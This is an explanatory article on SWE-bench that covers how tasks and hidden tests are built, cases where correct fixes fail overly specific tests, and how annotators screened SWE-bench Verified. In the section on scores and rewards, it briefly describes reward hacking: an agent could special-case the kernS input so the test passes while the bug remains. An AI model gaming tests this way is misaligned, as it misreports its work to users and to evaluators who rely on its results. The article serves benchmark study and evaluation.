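# Underspecified issues and overly specific tests in software engineering benchmarks

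## What is a SWE-bench task, and how is a fix graded?

Software engineering benchmarks measure how well AI systems write and repair code. Each is a collection of programming tasks with automatically graded answers. Grading usually means running tests, which are short programs that call the code and check the result. In SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it, each task is a bug report or feature request from a real software project, and the tests are the ones the project's developers wrote when they fixed the bug or added the feature.

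Two kinds of fault in a SWE-bench task can cause an AI system to fail even when it has repaired the bug properly. An underspecified issue is a task description that doesn't specify something a solver must know to pass the tests. An overly specific test rejects some correct fixes because it requires one implementation choice among several.

Much of the vocabulary comes from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. An issue is a ticket on which somebody reports a bug or asks for a feature. A pull request is a set of code changes that somebody proposes to add to the project. Other developers comment on it, ask for revisions, and either merge it or turn it down. A developer who fixes a bug often includes both the fix and new tests to check it in the same pull request. SWE-bench separates the two. The code change becomes the reference fix, which many papers call the gold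 patch (a patch is a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add). The tests become the hidden tests, which are used to grade other people's fixes and are not given to the solver.

### From pull request to task

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from 93,139 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the algebra system SymPy. They kept a pull request only if the project had merged it, it named an issue that it resolved, and it changed at least one test file. That left 11,407 candidates. For each one, they set up the project as it stood just before the pull request, added the pull request's tests, and ran them without and then with the reference fix. They kept the candidate if everything installed and ran and at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, about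 one in forty of the original pull requests. More than half of the tasks come from Django and SymPy.

The procedure is appealing largely because it needs little human labour. But the double run shows only that the reference fix passes the tests. It doesn't check whether a different, equally correct fix would also pass.

Jimenez and colleagues foresaw one version of the problem. If the reference fix introduces a new function and the tests call it by name, a solver who has read only the issue cannot guess that name, and the researchers remark that such a task may be impossible even for human developers. They therefore searched the output of the first test run, the one without the reference fix, for two Python errors that typically appear when code refers to a name that does not exist, and dropped every task that showed either. The filter is sensible, but it only catches missing names. If a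 test checks the exact wording of a message, the first run ends in an ordinary failure, which is what the procedure selects for, so the filter does not remove the task.

The solver gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the pull request. The median issue text is 140 words long, and the codebase has about 3,000 files on average, not counting tests. The paper's appendix gives two accounts of whether the task text includes early comments on the issue, but both exclude anything written after the pull request's first commit (its first saved change), since later comments might reveal the solution. The solver can read the tests that existed before the pull request, but not the versions in the pull request.

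In 2023 the solver was a language model that received the issue and a selection of files and wrote a patch in one go. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Since then the usual solver has been an agent, a language model that repeatedly searches and edits the files, runs commands and looks at the results before it submits a fix. The SWE-bench team's first agent resolved 12.47% of the tasks, and by August 2024 the best agents resolved 20%.

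### The grading rule

When the agent has finished, a program takes a fresh copy of the project, adds the hidden tests and then the agent's changes, and runs the test files that the original pull request changed. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, this happens inside a container, a sealed software environment, so that results don't depend on which computer runs the tests. If the agent's patch can't be applied to the code, even after an automatic attempt to repair it, the fix scores zero.

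Two lists of tests then determine the grade. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the reference fix and passed after it, and they are used to check whether the agent's fix removes the bug. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the reference fix, and they check that the agent's fix has not broken existing behavior. The agent resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes. A test that is missing from the output counts as failed.

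There is no partial credit. An agent that fixes the bug but breaks a test that used to pass scores zero, as does an agent that passes nine of ten FAIL_TO_PASS tests. Leaderboards report the resolve rate, which is the share of tasks on which an agent's fix passes all the tests.

The median task has 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests but only one FAIL_TO_PASS test. In a typical task, a single test therefore determines whether the agent is judged to have fixed the bug, and the result depends a good deal on what the test's author chose to check.

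### One task from start to finish

This works well when the task is sound. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened, presents a small SymPy bug as a model example of such a task.

SymPy handles expressions such as 2x/(x − 1) as formulas rather than as numbers. It often simplifies a formula as it reads it in, and its documentation suggests the function `kernS` for cases where this changes the structure of what the user entered. In an issue only a few lines long, one user reported that `kernS` crashed. The title gives the error, "'kern' referenced before assignment", and below it is a runnable snippet that passes the string `(2*x)/(x-1)` to `kernS` and raises an `UnboundLocalError`.

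Python raises this error when a function reads a local variable that has no value yet. So some path through `kernS` must never assign a value to `kern`, and this input takes that path. An agent would open the file, find the line that reads `kern`, and work backwards to the condition that skipped the assignment. It could then assign `kern` a value on every path, or prevent the later line from reading `kern` when it has no value. It can rerun the user's snippet to check whether the crash is gone.

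The pull request that originally fixed the bug added this line to SymPy's tests:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

The test calls `kernS` with the string from the issue and checks that the result equals the expression 2x/(x − 1). Without a fix, the call crashes and the test fails. The test passes with the reference fix, either of the repairs just described, or any other repair that makes `kernS` work, because it checks only what the function returns, not how it is written.

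Even this issue is incomplete, because the user reports a crash without saying what `kernS` should return. But the function's job is to turn the text of a formula into the formula itself, so there is little doubt about the correct result. The developers OpenAI asked to rate the task gave it the best possible mark for both the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the test. A competent reader of the issue could have written the hidden test without seeing it.

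### Tests written for another purpose

The `kernS` test is a fair way to grade a fix because its author tested exactly what the user had reported. Developers don't have to do that, and following good practice often means testing something different.

SymPy's guide for contributors, *Writing Tests*, asks for a regression test with every bug fix, meaning a test that would have failed before the fix and passes after it. It adds that such tests should cover the underlying fix and not just the problem in the original report. Its example is an issue about the function `residue()`, which returned 0 for an expression whose residue is not 0. The developers traced the fault to a different method, `as_leading_term()`. Their pull request added a test for `residue()` and tests for `as_leading_term()`, one of which covers a related bug with its own issue number.

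This is clearly the right thing to do for SymPy. But if the pull request were used as a benchmark task, a solver who made `residue()` return correct values some other way, without changing `as_leading_term()`, would fix the reported problem and still fail the tests. Whether that solver deserves to fail is debatable, since a fault remains in the library. However, the solver could not have known from the complaint about `residue()` alone that the tests would cover `as_leading_term()`.

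Whoever writes a pull request's tests normally knows what the fix looks like, and reviewers may change both the tests and the fix before the merge. Developers often settle names, default values and the wording of messages in the review discussion, which the agent cannot read. OpenAI describes one task in which the hidden test requires a warning with exact wording that the developers chose only after discussing it in the pull request.

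Excess precision of this kind causes a project almost no trouble, because the tests only have to pass with the implementation submitted alongside them and its later versions. If a developer rewords the warning, they update the test too. An agent can't do this because the tests are hidden from it. Jimenez and colleagues say one merit of their benchmark is that models may find novel solutions that differ from the original pull request, but those solutions must still pass tests written around that pull request.

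### A score, a reward and two kinds of error

The hidden tests' pass or fail result is primarily a benchmark result, but it can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever earned the higher rewards. Tests can supply the reward without a human reading the code, with one for a pass and zero for a fail, but any fault in the tests then becomes a fault in the training signal. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate developers' fixes, using 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 other projects, which required no tests.

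Reward hacking means scoring well on the grader without doing what the task was meant to accomplish. For example, an agent could satisfy the new assertion by making `kernS` return the right answer for the one string in the issue while leaving the bug in place for every other input.

A grader can make two kinds of error. Overly specific tests cause false rejections, in which a correct fix is graded as failed. The other error is false acceptance, in which a wrong fix is graded as passed. This can result from a trick, as with `kernS`, or from a sincere attempt that is incomplete when the tests are too weak to expose the gap. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) and *SWE-ABS* (2026) both document such incomplete fixes in SymPy tasks.

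False rejections pull the resolve rate down and false acceptances push it up, so the rate by itself reveals little about either. Suppose a share *p* of an agent's fixes is correct, the tests reject a share *r* of the correct ones, and they accept a share *a* of the wrong ones. Then

resolve rate = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose 60% of a model's fixes are correct, and the tests reject 10% of the correct fixes and accept 15% of the incorrect ones. The resolve rate is then 54% + 6% = 60%, which matches the true share of correct fixes. Yet the tests have graded 12% of the tasks wrongly, rejecting a correct fix in half of them and accepting an incorrect fix in the other half. These errors cancel out in a leaderboard score but not in reinforcement learning, where each attempt is rewarded separately, so the model loses reward for some correct fixes and gains it for some incorrect ones.

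## How can a correct fix fail the hidden tests?

A correct fix fails when a hidden test requires something the solver had no good way to know. In the five tasks below, the missing information is the wording of a message, the name of a function, two additional bugs, a return value and a data type. The last four are in SWE-bench Verified, so they passed the developers' screening.

### An exact message

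scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning. The task scikit-learn-14520 began when a user read the source code of `TfidfVectorizer`, a tool that turns texts into tables of word weights. One of its methods accepts an argument named `copy` and then ignores it, because a later line always uses `copy=False`. The user described this and asked whether they were missing something.

A developer could make `copy` work, delete it, or keep it for now and warn users that it will be removed. scikit-learn's developers chose the warning. The hidden test, which OpenAI reproduces, passes `copy=True` and expects a `DeprecationWarning`, Python's standard warning for features due to be removed. The warning must include the text "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a sentence about the parameter's removal in version 0.24.

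If a solver makes `copy` work, the test fails because no warning appears. It also fails if the solver guesses that the project wants a deprecation and warns that "the copy argument has no effect", because the warning has the right type but doesn't match the expected text.

Sometimes an issue omits only the exact wording that the test requires. In astropy-13033, from the astronomy library Astropy, a user asked for an error message that identifies which required columns are missing from the data. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026), which classifies mismatches between issues and pull requests, lists this task because the test compares the error with one precise string, so an equally informative message with different wording fails.

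### An unstated name

Pylint checks Python code, and its companion tool `pyreverse` draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue pylint-4551, a user asked for `pyreverse` to read type hints, which are optional notes that say what type a value should have. The issue is clear for a feature request, since it includes a three-line example and the output the user wants, `a : String`.

The developers' pull request added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and one of the hidden test files imports it by name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that a fix without that function causes an `ImportError` when the test runner loads the file. The runner can't run any test in a file it fails to load, and SWE-bench counts missing tests as failed. A fix that makes the diagrams correctly show `a : String` therefore gets the same grade as no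 change at all.

OpenAI acknowledges that some models might create such a function. They would also have to put it in the module `pylint.pyreverse.utils`, because the test imports it from there. Jimenez and colleagues built their filter for missing names to remove tasks like this one, and it isn't clear why this one got through. In other tasks, the missing name is that of a parameter, such as `edit_only` in django-14725.

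### Behaviour from other issues

SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` solves the equation

*xⁿ* ≡ *a* (mod *p*)

SymPy's `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` is meant to find whole numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. In the issue behind sympy-18199, a user reports that the function misses the root *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` doesn't return 0, even though 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17. A solver can fix this by including 0 in the answer whenever *p* divides *a*.

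The pull request that fixed this bug also closed two other issues. Its release note describes the change as support for composite moduli, which are values of *p* that aren't prime. That is a much larger job, usually done by solving the equation separately for each prime power that divides *p* and then combining the results. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the task description contains the text of only one. OpenAI found that models often implemented the described repair correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues, which gave them a score of zero because there was no partial credit.

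This fault comes from how SWE-bench pairs issues with pull requests, and it can arise whenever one pull request closes several issues. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in sphinx-10614, where the pull request closes three issues but the task again describes only one.

Tests can also require extra behaviour because of where the developers chose to make a repair. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), a study of tests that check more than the task description specifies, gives django-13794 as an example. A user reported that Django's `add` filter, which joins two values in a web page template, returned nothing when one value was a lazy string (a string that Django works out only when it needs it). The test also adds two lazy *integers* with a plus sign, outside the filter. If a solver repairs the filter itself, everything in the issue works, but that test fails.

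### An arbitrary value

Django's `SelectDateWidget` lets website visitors enter a date through three menus. Slak reported in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError* that anyone could crash a page by sending it the year 1234567821345678. Python raises an `OverflowError` when it tries to build a date from a number that large, and the widget's `value_from_datadict` method didn't catch the error. Slak identified the faulty line and explained how to reproduce the crash, but didn't specify what the method should return instead.

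In Django 2.2, an earlier version, the method already catches `ValueError`, which Python raises for impossible dates such as 31 February. It then returns the submitted year, month and day joined by hyphens, so the obvious fix is to treat an `OverflowError` the same way. If the visitor also sent 1 for the month and the day, the method would return `"1234567821345678-1-1"`, and the page would no longer crash.

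This fix fails because the hidden test for django-16667 requires exactly `"0-0-0"`. The value this fix returns is also sensible. Neither value is a date, and in Django 2.2's code the widget has no year, month or day to show for either one when it displays the form again.

### The right value in the wrong type

In the last example, the difference is one that no visitor to the website could see. In *AuthenticationForm's username field doesn't set maxlength HTML attribute*, Felisiak reported that Django's login form had lost the HTML attribute that limits how many characters a browser accepts. If the limit is 255, a repaired form should contain `maxlength="255"`.

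The test for django-11790 checks the value that Django stores before it writes the page, rather than the HTML, and requires the integer `255`. A fix that stores the string `'255'` produces the same HTML but fails the test, because the two values are unequal in Python.

A careful developer might also store the limit as a string. Code on an old Django ticket shows that `CharField`, the general text field on which the username field builds, converts the limit to a string, so a solver who reuses this code gets `'255'`. When Aggarwal and Hu changed the test to check the HTML and regraded 23 fixes that had failed, 22 passed.

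The developers saw several possible fixes. On the ticket, they considered setting the limit in the username field or in the login form, and repeatedly reconsidered whether to restore a length check on the server too. One of them apologised for the indecision and called the problem "significantly more complex than it at first appears".

### Three nested sets

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, offer a compact way to describe what has gone wrong. Their method, TestJack, searches for incorrect fixes that pass a benchmark's tests, and to define it they compare three sets of behaviour. B(T) is the behaviour that the tests check. B(P) is the behaviour that the task description requires, either explicitly or by implication from the description and the project's documented behaviour. B(G) is the behaviour of the reference fix. They assume that

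B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

The tests check only what the description requires, and the reference fix meets every requirement in the description. The reference fix may also do more, because its author had to settle details that the description left open.

Let B(*s*) be the behaviour of a submitted fix *s*. The fix is correct if B(P) ⊆ B(*s*), and it passes if B(T) ⊆ B(*s*). When the assumption holds, every correct fix passes, since B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(*s*). An overly specific test breaks the inclusion B(T) ⊆ B(P), and this guarantee goes with it. For an oversized year in django-16667, the sets look like this:

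- B(P) contains "the method does not raise an `OverflowError`".
- B(T) contains "the method returns `"0-0-0"`".
- B(G) contains both.
- B(*s*), for the fix that follows the existing code, contains "the method does not raise an `OverflowError`" and "the method returns `"1234567821345678-1-1"`".

The fix is correct because it does what the description requires, but it fails the hidden tests because it lacks the return value in B(T), which was an incidental choice in the reference fix.

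SWE-bench's double test run can't detect this, because it confirms only that B(T) ⊆ B(G), which is true in all five examples, and never compares B(T) with B(P). Yao and colleagues acknowledge that B(T) ⊆ B(P) can be false and that the benchmark's verdict is then unfair to the solver. They set such tasks aside because auditing individual fixes can't repair a faulty task. They look instead for required behaviour that no test checks, a fault that causes false acceptances and can occur in the same task as the first.

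Some hidden tests check details that users can't observe, such as whether the code for `pyreverse` contains a function named `get_annotation`. Aggarwal and Hu therefore distinguish two degrees of overspecification. They call a test mildly overspecified if it checks something observable but accepts only one of several valid choices, such as an exact message. They call it significantly overspecified if it checks how the fix is implemented, for example by requiring a new name or inspecting internal state.

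### One gap and two repairs

Changing either the issue or the test would make django-16667 fair. Slak could have written that the method should return `"0-0-0"`, or the test could accept any return value. Most such tasks could be fixed in either of these ways. The loosened tests below follow the kinds of repair that Aggarwal and Hu recommend, and the last is the one they made.

| Task | Addition to the description | Change to the test |
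|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn-14520 | Deprecate `copy`, with this exact warning | Accept any deprecation warning about `copy` |
| pylint-4551 | Give the new function's name, module and purpose | Check the diagram for `a : String` |
| sympy-18199 | Include the text of the other two issues | Remove the checks for the other two issues |
| django-16667 | Return `"0-0-0"` for oversized values | Check only that the method returns without an error |
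| django-11790 | Store the limit as an integer | Check the HTML for `maxlength="255"` |

The repairs produce different tasks. Adding the two missing issues to sympy-18199 turns a small bug fix into a substantial mathematical task, whereas removing the extra checks keeps it small. Naming `get_annotation` gives the solver part of the developers' design.

Loosening the test may not be enough. Even the looser test for scikit-learn-14520 rejects a fix that makes `copy` work, though the user never asked for a deprecation. A loosened test must also still fail on the unrepaired code, or it can't show whether the bug was fixed. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model edit the tests and told it to decline if no edit could both meet that condition and accept other correct fixes. For scikit-learn-14520, it is probably better to state in the description what the project wants.

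The developers often had the missing information when they did the work. Slak attached a patch to the ticket, and Felisiak's ticket came with a regression test. scikit-learn's developers had discussed the warning. Wang and colleagues report that in sympy-20916, a maintainer asked for more detail and the reporter supplied code with key information that the task description lacks. The developers had no reason to copy this into the original issue, because the people involved could already read it.

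Yao and colleagues trace underspecification to a difference in background knowledge. Authors leave out what they expect any reader to infer, so a description that seems complete to its author is incomplete for a reader who lacks the author's knowledge. Yao and colleagues apply this to requirements that no test checks, where missing one doesn't make a solver fail. When a test does check an unstated requirement, a correct fix can fail, because B(T) lies inside B(P) as the author reads the description but not as the solver reads it.

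In February 2026, OpenAI divided faulty tests into narrow tests, which enforce particular implementation details, and wide tests, which check functionality missing from the description. Its examples were pylint-4551 for narrow tests and sympy-18199 for wide tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the newer benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts" in its footnotes. Under the new terms, a task like sympy-18199 has a faulty description rather than faulty tests.

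The new name suits sympy-18199, since adding the two missing issues to the task description would fix it. But adding a sentence about `get_annotation` would also fix pylint-4551, which is still classified as a problem with the tests. The categories reflect which repair seems more natural, and people can disagree about that. The human reviewers in the July audit were more likely than OpenAI's automated pipeline to give a single task several labels.

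An underspecified issue and an overly specific test are not always the same fault. Aggarwal and Hu collected 112 SWE-bench tasks for which all three of OpenAI's annotators rated the issue as clear but thought the tests might reject valid fixes. Felisiak's report shows how both judgements can be right, because it makes clear what needs repair but gives no way to infer that the test requires an integer. An issue can also be vague about something that no test checks. The two faults are the same only where a test checks a point that the issue leaves open, which is also where they cause a solver to fail the task.

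### What a competent developer can work out

Many omissions are harmless because a developer can infer the missing details from the code. The user who reported the `kernS` crash didn't state what the function should return, but this was fairly clear from its purpose. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code so they could tell such ambiguity from true underspecification.

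Aggarwal and Hu imagine several competent developers on the project who each fix the bug correctly, knowing the description but not the tests or the original solution, and ask whether all of their fixes would pass. To answer, they list everything the tests require and mark each item as stated in the description, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For instance, standard exception types and behaviour that matches an existing pattern count as settled.

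It is easy to misjudge which behaviors a bug report specifies. Aggarwal and Hu illustrate a fair test with an invented bug in which `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 when it should return 3.0. They consider it fair to test that `round_half(-2.5)` returns −3.0 because, they argue, the description allows no other reasonable reading. But the bug report fits two common rules, rounding halves away from zero and rounding them upward. Both give 3.0 for the first input, but rounding upward gives −2.0 for the second.

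Researchers also differ on how many fixes must fail before they blame the benchmark rather than the solver. Aggarwal and Hu fault a test if it rejects a single reasonable fix, even if most developers would choose what the test expects. Yao and colleagues, who study unstated requirements, run a new test for each requirement on fixes from several models and blame the description only if more than half of the models skip the requirement. They concede that this rule is imperfect, since a model may understand a requirement but skip it because untested work earns no credit, or several models may share a misreading. Aggarwal and Hu's standard is the right one for deciding whether a test can reject a correct fix, but how often the test does so depends on the fixes solvers write.

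Reading the code more carefully does not always help a solver pass the hidden tests. In both Django examples, the existing code supports a different fix from the one the test requires. A solver who studies how the widget handles impossible dates, or how `CharField` stores its limit, therefore has more reason to write the fix that fails.

### When the description and the tests disagree

In the cases so far, the description leaves something out, but a solver who guesses correctly could still satisfy both the description and the tests. OpenAI uses a separate category, the misleading prompt, for descriptions that direct the solver towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

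A milder case is django-12308. The user wanted Django's administration pages to display a certain kind of stored data as valid JSON, a standard text format, and proposed calling an existing method, `prepare_value`. According to Aggarwal and Hu, one hidden check uses data that JSON can't represent and requires Django to display it in Python's own notation. Calling `prepare_value` on this data raises an error, so a solver who only follows the proposal will fail. When Aggarwal and Hu removed that check, all 20 failed fixes they regraded passed. A solver could satisfy both the user and the test by catching the error. In pylint-4661, no fix can satisfy both, because the issue names one directory and the test requires another.

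When the description contradicts the tests, both inclusions fail. A fix that does everything in B(P) can't also do everything in B(T). The reference fix passes the tests, so it must violate the description, which means B(P) ⊆ B(G) is false as well. Adding a sentence to the description won't help unless somebody also removes the instruction that conflicts with the tests.

Hidden tests can conflict with the issue when developers change their minds after a user files it. Wang and colleagues describe tasks in which the maintainers agreed on different behaviour in the later discussion. The pull request follows that agreement, but the task description still contains the old request.

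## How did human annotators build SWE-bench Verified?

A developer who reads the issue and the hidden tests side by side can spot many of the faults described above. In 2024, OpenAI recruited 93 developers to do this for 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. It then released SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 of the tasks that passed their review.

OpenAI wanted better tasks because it used SWE-bench as a safety evaluation. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company tracks dangerous capabilities in its models, and autonomous software engineering was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. If many of the tasks are impossible, a company could underestimate its model's capabilities. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of SWE-bench's faults, and names three: overly specific tests, underspecified issues, and software environments so hard to set up that tests could fail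 whatever the fix. The company and SWE-bench's creators dealt with the environment problem by moving the grading into containers, but people had to read the tasks to find the other two faults.

### What the annotators did

The 1,699 tasks were a random sample of about three quarters of SWE-bench. OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and built onboarding tests from them. Every prospective annotator had to pass these tests and received detailed feedback. The annotators all had experience with Python but weren't necessarily experts in Django, SymPy or the other projects, so OpenAI gave them time to get to know each codebase. Three annotators then reviewed each task separately, making 5,097 reviews in total, or about 55 per person. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SPICE* that the labelling took about 2,265 hours.

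Following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, annotators opened the original pull request, looked at the relevant code and then read the issue text. OpenAI told them not to follow links or read the discussion below the issue, because the solver would have neither. They imagined an experienced engineer who had the codebase and the issue but couldn't ask for clarification, and rated whether the issue was "well-specified enough for a meaningful attempt at a solution". Next, they studied the reference fix and the hidden tests, and rated whether the tests were "well-scoped such that all reasonable solutions to the issue should pass". They explained each rating in at least 100 characters.

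| Rating | Issue text | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "it is clear what is required for a successful solution" | "perfectly cover all possible solutions" |
| 1 | "some blanks to fill in", but one sensible reading | Accept "the majority of correct solutions" but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | "vague and there is room for ambiguity" | "some perfectly reasonable solutions may be missed" |
| 3 | "almost impossible to understand what you are being asked to do" | "too narrow/broad", or aimed at something other than the issue |

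OpenAI treated ratings of 0 and 1 as minor and discarded tasks rated 2 or 3, so the decision on the tests depended on whether an annotator considered a correct fix that fails them "unusual" or "perfectly reasonable". The instructions use scikit-learn-14520, with its exact deprecation warning, as the example of a 2 for the issue and a 3 for the tests. A much closer case is django-11790, where a solver who stores the username limit as a string fails the test. Annotators could disagree about whether that fix is unusual, because a limit is naturally a number, or perfectly reasonable, because it reuses Django's own code. The task is in SWE-bench Verified, so all three annotators must have rated its tests 0 or 1.

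Annotators opened the pull request before they rated the issue, which may have made some issues look clearer than they are. It is hard to judge how a description reads to someone who doesn't know the solution when you have just seen it.

Annotators also estimated how long the task would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours working with the codebase: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. If the issue was too vague to solve, they were to assume somebody had clarified what the solution should do, but not how to write it. Finally, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and could flag any other major problem and explain it in their own words.

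OpenAI did not separately ask annotators whether the tests would accept wrong fixes. An annotator who noticed that a wrong fix could easily pass had to report it as another major problem. Annotators therefore mainly looked for tasks that a good solver could fail unfairly, and the review protected much less against tests that are too weak.

### One objection was enough

For each question, OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and dropped the task if either result was 2 or 3. One annotator could therefore remove a task. OpenAI chose this rule because annotators can easily overlook a fault, and accepted that the rule would also discard sound tasks. It also dropped every task with another major problem.

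An example shows what the rule gains and costs. Suppose each annotator wrongly flags a sound task 10% of the time and misses a real fault 40% of the time, and suppose their errors are independent. A task survives only if all three annotators pass it, so

share of sound tasks lost = 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

share of faulty tasks that survive = 0.4³ ≈ 6%

A majority vote would discard only 3% of the sound tasks but would keep 35% of the faulty ones. The strict rule was a sensible choice because OpenAI had far more tasks than it needed and could do without some sound ones.

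The 6% is a share of the faulty tasks, not of the finished benchmark. If 600 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, then 38 faulty tasks remain alongside 292 sound ones, so about 12% of the finished benchmark is faulty.

Real annotators' errors aren't independent, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose each annotator has a 10% chance of missing an obvious fault and a 70% chance of missing a subtle one, and the two kinds are equally common. The average miss rate is still 40%, but now 17% of the faulty tasks go undetected instead of 6%, and almost all of those have subtle faults. OpenAI's annotators also worked from the same instructions and had all seen the same reference fix, so they were likely to miss the same faults.

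Some labels suggest that all the annotators of a task missed the same flaw. In its instructions, OpenAI called new functions, variable names and error messages the most common source of unfair tests, and asked annotators to check for them carefully. Yet all three annotators passed pylint-4551, where a test file imports a function that the issue never mentions. OpenAI later found many other faulty tasks among the 500.

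Researchers at Zhejiang University reused the labels for *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) and found more problems that all three annotators had missed. Two of the researchers rechecked each of the roughly 980 tasks on which the annotators had agreed about the tests. They discarded 148, mostly because all three annotators had accepted a test that requires an exact error message missing from the issue. The 148 also include tasks on which the two researchers couldn't agree.

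Some of these may not have been mistakes. In one of the researchers' examples, a Django user complains that some commands print a stack trace instead of a readable usage message, and the test expects a message ending in "argument bar: invalid int value: 'twelve'". Python's standard argument parser appears to produce that wording by itself, so a fix that restores the normal formatting would probably pass without any guessing. But the annotators weren't consistent about exact messages. In django-15869, where the issue asks Django to deprecate a template filter, they all rejected the test because it checks the exact text of the warning.

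### What the review removed

At least one annotator rated the issue text 2 or 3 in 38.3% of the tasks, and at least one rated the tests 2 or 3 in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks because of these ratings or other major problems.

These percentages imply a large overlap. The first two add up to 99.4%, so at least 31.1% of all tasks, and at least four in five of those with a flagged issue, had both kinds of objection. The overlap makes sense because when an issue leaves a choice open, the tests often check for the choice the developers made. Tasks with flagged tests had a flagged issue less often, and up to 30% of all tasks had flagged tests but no objection to the issue text.

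About 540 tasks remained. OpenAI included as many as possible of the tasks that annotators estimated would take more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. This left out only about 40 tasks, so it can't have changed the mix much. The final set has 196 tasks estimated to take less than 15 minutes and only 45 estimated to take more than an hour.

The review changed the mix of task difficulties far more. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) gives difficulty estimates for all 1,699 tasks, and 22.2% of them, or about 377, were in the two longest time bands. If the 45 long tasks in SWE-bench Verified are the only ones that passed the review, the pass rate was 12% for long tasks and about 37% for shorter ones.

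A likely reason is that larger changes involve more names, messages and default values for the tests to check. In the labels that the Zhejiang researchers kept, the reference fix changed 78 lines on average when all three annotators rejected the tests, but only 14 when all three accepted them. When all three rejected the issue text, the fix changed 74 lines on average, compared with 26 when all three accepted it. OpenAI says it was trying to remove infeasible tasks, not difficult ones, but the two are hard to separate because screening for fair tests also favours small changes.

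Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the screening also makes the benchmark less like everyday engineering. Engineers often receive vague requests and rely on experience to work out what the person wants. The annotators removed many such tasks, including some that a solver might have managed with more context. This loss of realism seems acceptable for the sake of a fair test, but it means that a high score on SWE-bench Verified mostly shows skill at small, clearly described repairs. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87% of the 500 tasks as bug fixes and only 9% as feature requests.

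### How much the annotators disagreed

OpenAI published all of the individual labels, so other researchers could measure how often the annotators agreed. The Zhejiang researchers' counts, with the tasks they discarded added back, give roughly the following picture:

| | At least one annotator objected | All three objected |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | about 650 tasks | 61 tasks |
| Hidden tests | about 1,040 tasks | 321 tasks |

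So in most of the tasks with an objection, at least one annotator saw no serious problem. Annotators agreed more about the tests than about the issue text. The 112 tasks with clear issues that Aggarwal and Hu collected are about a third of the 321.

If OpenAI had removed a task only when all three annotators objected to the same part of it, it would have removed at most 382 tasks (22%) for these two faults. The 68.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many SWE-bench tasks are faulty, because it depends heavily on the rule for combining the ratings. The rule was also much stricter than a typical annotator. One or two of the three annotators objected in each disputed task, so the average annotator must have objected to 15–27% of the issue texts and 33–47% of the tests.

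Later reviews based on OpenAI's guidelines removed a much smaller share of tasks. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven programming languages other than Python, two annotators labelled each task, compared answers and settled on one label. That review kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, removing about a third. The review for *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), which covers mobile apps, removed 24.8% of 541 tasks. These reviews covered other projects and used other annotators, so the different rules can't explain the whole gap.

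Oliva and colleagues measured agreement among OpenAI's annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.67 before relying on labels. Oliva and colleagues grouped the ratings into acceptable (0 or 1) and unacceptable (2 or 3), and found an alpha of 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the issue text, though they report the second figure as 0.21 elsewhere in their paper.

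Experts agreed with each other no better than the hired annotators, who didn't know the projects. Oliva and colleagues applied the same rubric to 840 tasks from another dataset, SWE-Gym. Their seven annotators all had a doctorate or advanced graduate training in software engineering and at least three years of professional experience. They spent a week studying OpenAI's published labels, then met at least weekly to discuss conflicts. Their weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for issue text and from just below zero to 0.39 for tests.

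Knowing the project did seem to matter, though. The team agreed most about tests in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a project they had already discussed in depth. They agreed least in the fourth week, when they reached SQLGlot, which they didn't know well enough to judge its tests. Two-hour introductions and written summaries of each project didn't make up for this. OpenAI's annotators, who also had to learn codebases as they went, probably faced the same problem. Whether a failed fix is "perfectly reasonable" often depends on the project's conventions, which a newcomer may not know.

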